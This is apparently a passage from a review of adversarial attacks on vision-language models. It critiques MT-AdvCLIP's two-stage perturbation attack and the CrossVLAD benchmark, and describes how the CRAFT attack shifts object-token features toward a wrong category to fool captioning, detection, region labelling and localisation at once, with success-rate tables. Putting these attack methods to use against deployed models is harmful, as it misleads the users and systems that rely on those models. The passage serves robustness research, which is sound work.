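### Do detection and segmentation make better surrogates?

Liu and colleagues say that perturbations from detection and segmentation models often transfer better than those from coarser tasks, such as matching images with texts. They attribute this to the richer gradients that pixel-level tasks give. Their two-stage attack, MT-AdvCLIP, builds on this idea and brings in CLIP only in the second stage.

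Their own single-model results suggest the opposite, since the perturbation made on CLIP hurt the detector more than the one made on the detector hurt CLIP. SGA, an existing attack on CLIP, lowered the detector's score by 21.7%. In tests by Pulfer and colleagues, attacks also transferred better from classification, the coarser task, than from segmentation.

The experiments do support the claim that a detector's perturbation survives interference better. Liu and colleagues varied the order of the two attacks and how they split a total budget of 8.

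| Order | Budget for detector | Budget for CLIP | Detector score lost | CLIP score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, then detector | 2 | 6 | 58.5% | 98.6% |
| CLIP, then detector | 6 | 2 | 98.0% | 14.5% |
| Detector, then CLIP | 2 | 6 | 60.7% | 99.4% |
| Detector, then CLIP | 6 | 2 | 89.8% | 99.4% |

A small detector perturbation kept most of its effect when a larger CLIP perturbation followed it (third row), but in the reverse order, a small CLIP perturbation lost nearly all of its effect (second row). The paper's main comparison gives 78.8% rather than 89.8% for the detector in the last row, and its headline average uses the lower figure.

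When a segmentation model replaced the detector, the same split removed 74.9% of the mIoU and 91.7% of CLIP's score. None of the MT-AdvCLIP results measure transfer to an unseen model, because the attack takes gradients from both models. The attack also uses task information, because its first stage needs the task's labels and loss and its second needs a set of candidate texts.

### One image, four instructions

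Some newer models take an instruction, such as "describe the image" or "find the dog", and write the answer as text or coordinates instead of using a separate head for each task. An attacker can't know which instruction will come with the altered image. *One Object, Multiple Lies* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CrossVLAD, a benchmark for this situation.

The benchmark contains 3,000 COCO images, each with an object that the attacker wants the model to mistake for something specific, such as a bicycle for a motorcycle. The model has to caption the image, detect its objects, label a given region and locate a named object. The main score is the share of images for which one perturbation produces the intended mistake in all four tasks. This share can't be calculated from each task's success rate alone, because an attack that succeeds on half the images in each of two tasks may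 succeed on the same half in both, or never on the same image.

Zhao and colleagues' attack, CRAFT, finds the tokens that cover the object and moves their features towards the text features of the wrong category and away from those of other categories. It doesn't use a task-specific loss, but it does need the object's box and the category names. They compared it with attacks that each use one task's loss. All attacks had a budget of 16 and full access to the target model, Florence-2, with its original weights. The table gives success rates in per cent.

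| Attack | Captioning | Detection | Region label | Location | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning loss | 93.5 | 24.1 | 34.6 | 29.6 | 21.3 |
| Detection loss | 45.1 | 82.7 | 68.3 | 51.8 | 31.6 |
| Region-label loss | 52.3 | 54.8 | 70.3 | 72.4 | 42.0 |
| Location loss | 24.4 | 25.7 | 27.7 | 73.6 | 15.3 |
| CRAFT | 76.5 | 56.5 | 84.9 | 64.9 | 47.1 |

CRAFT did best on all four tasks together, but the region-label loss came close. These results partly support the idea that finer tasks transfer better, since the detection loss affected captions more than the captioning loss affected detection. But the location loss also concerns spatial detail, and it transferred worst. The two best single losses concern what a particular object is, which is also what the attacker wants to change.

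If CRAFT's successes on the four tasks were independent, it would succeed on all four for 24% of images. The actual rate was almost twice that, so the perturbation tends to work on either most of the tasks or few of them.

On OFA and UnifiedIO-2, two other models of this kind, CRAFT fooled all four tasks on 28.6% and 48.5% of images, while the best competing attack did so on 8.7% and 9.8%. The figures for UnifiedIO-2 can't all be exact, because the reported rates for fooling three and four tasks at once imply more successes than the four single-task rates allow.

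CRAFT's advantage depends heavily on knowing where the object is. When Zhao and colleagues used the features of the whole image instead of the object's tokens, its success rate on Florence-2 fell from 47.1% to 15.0%. The best variant that didn't use the object's bounding box reached 25.7%.
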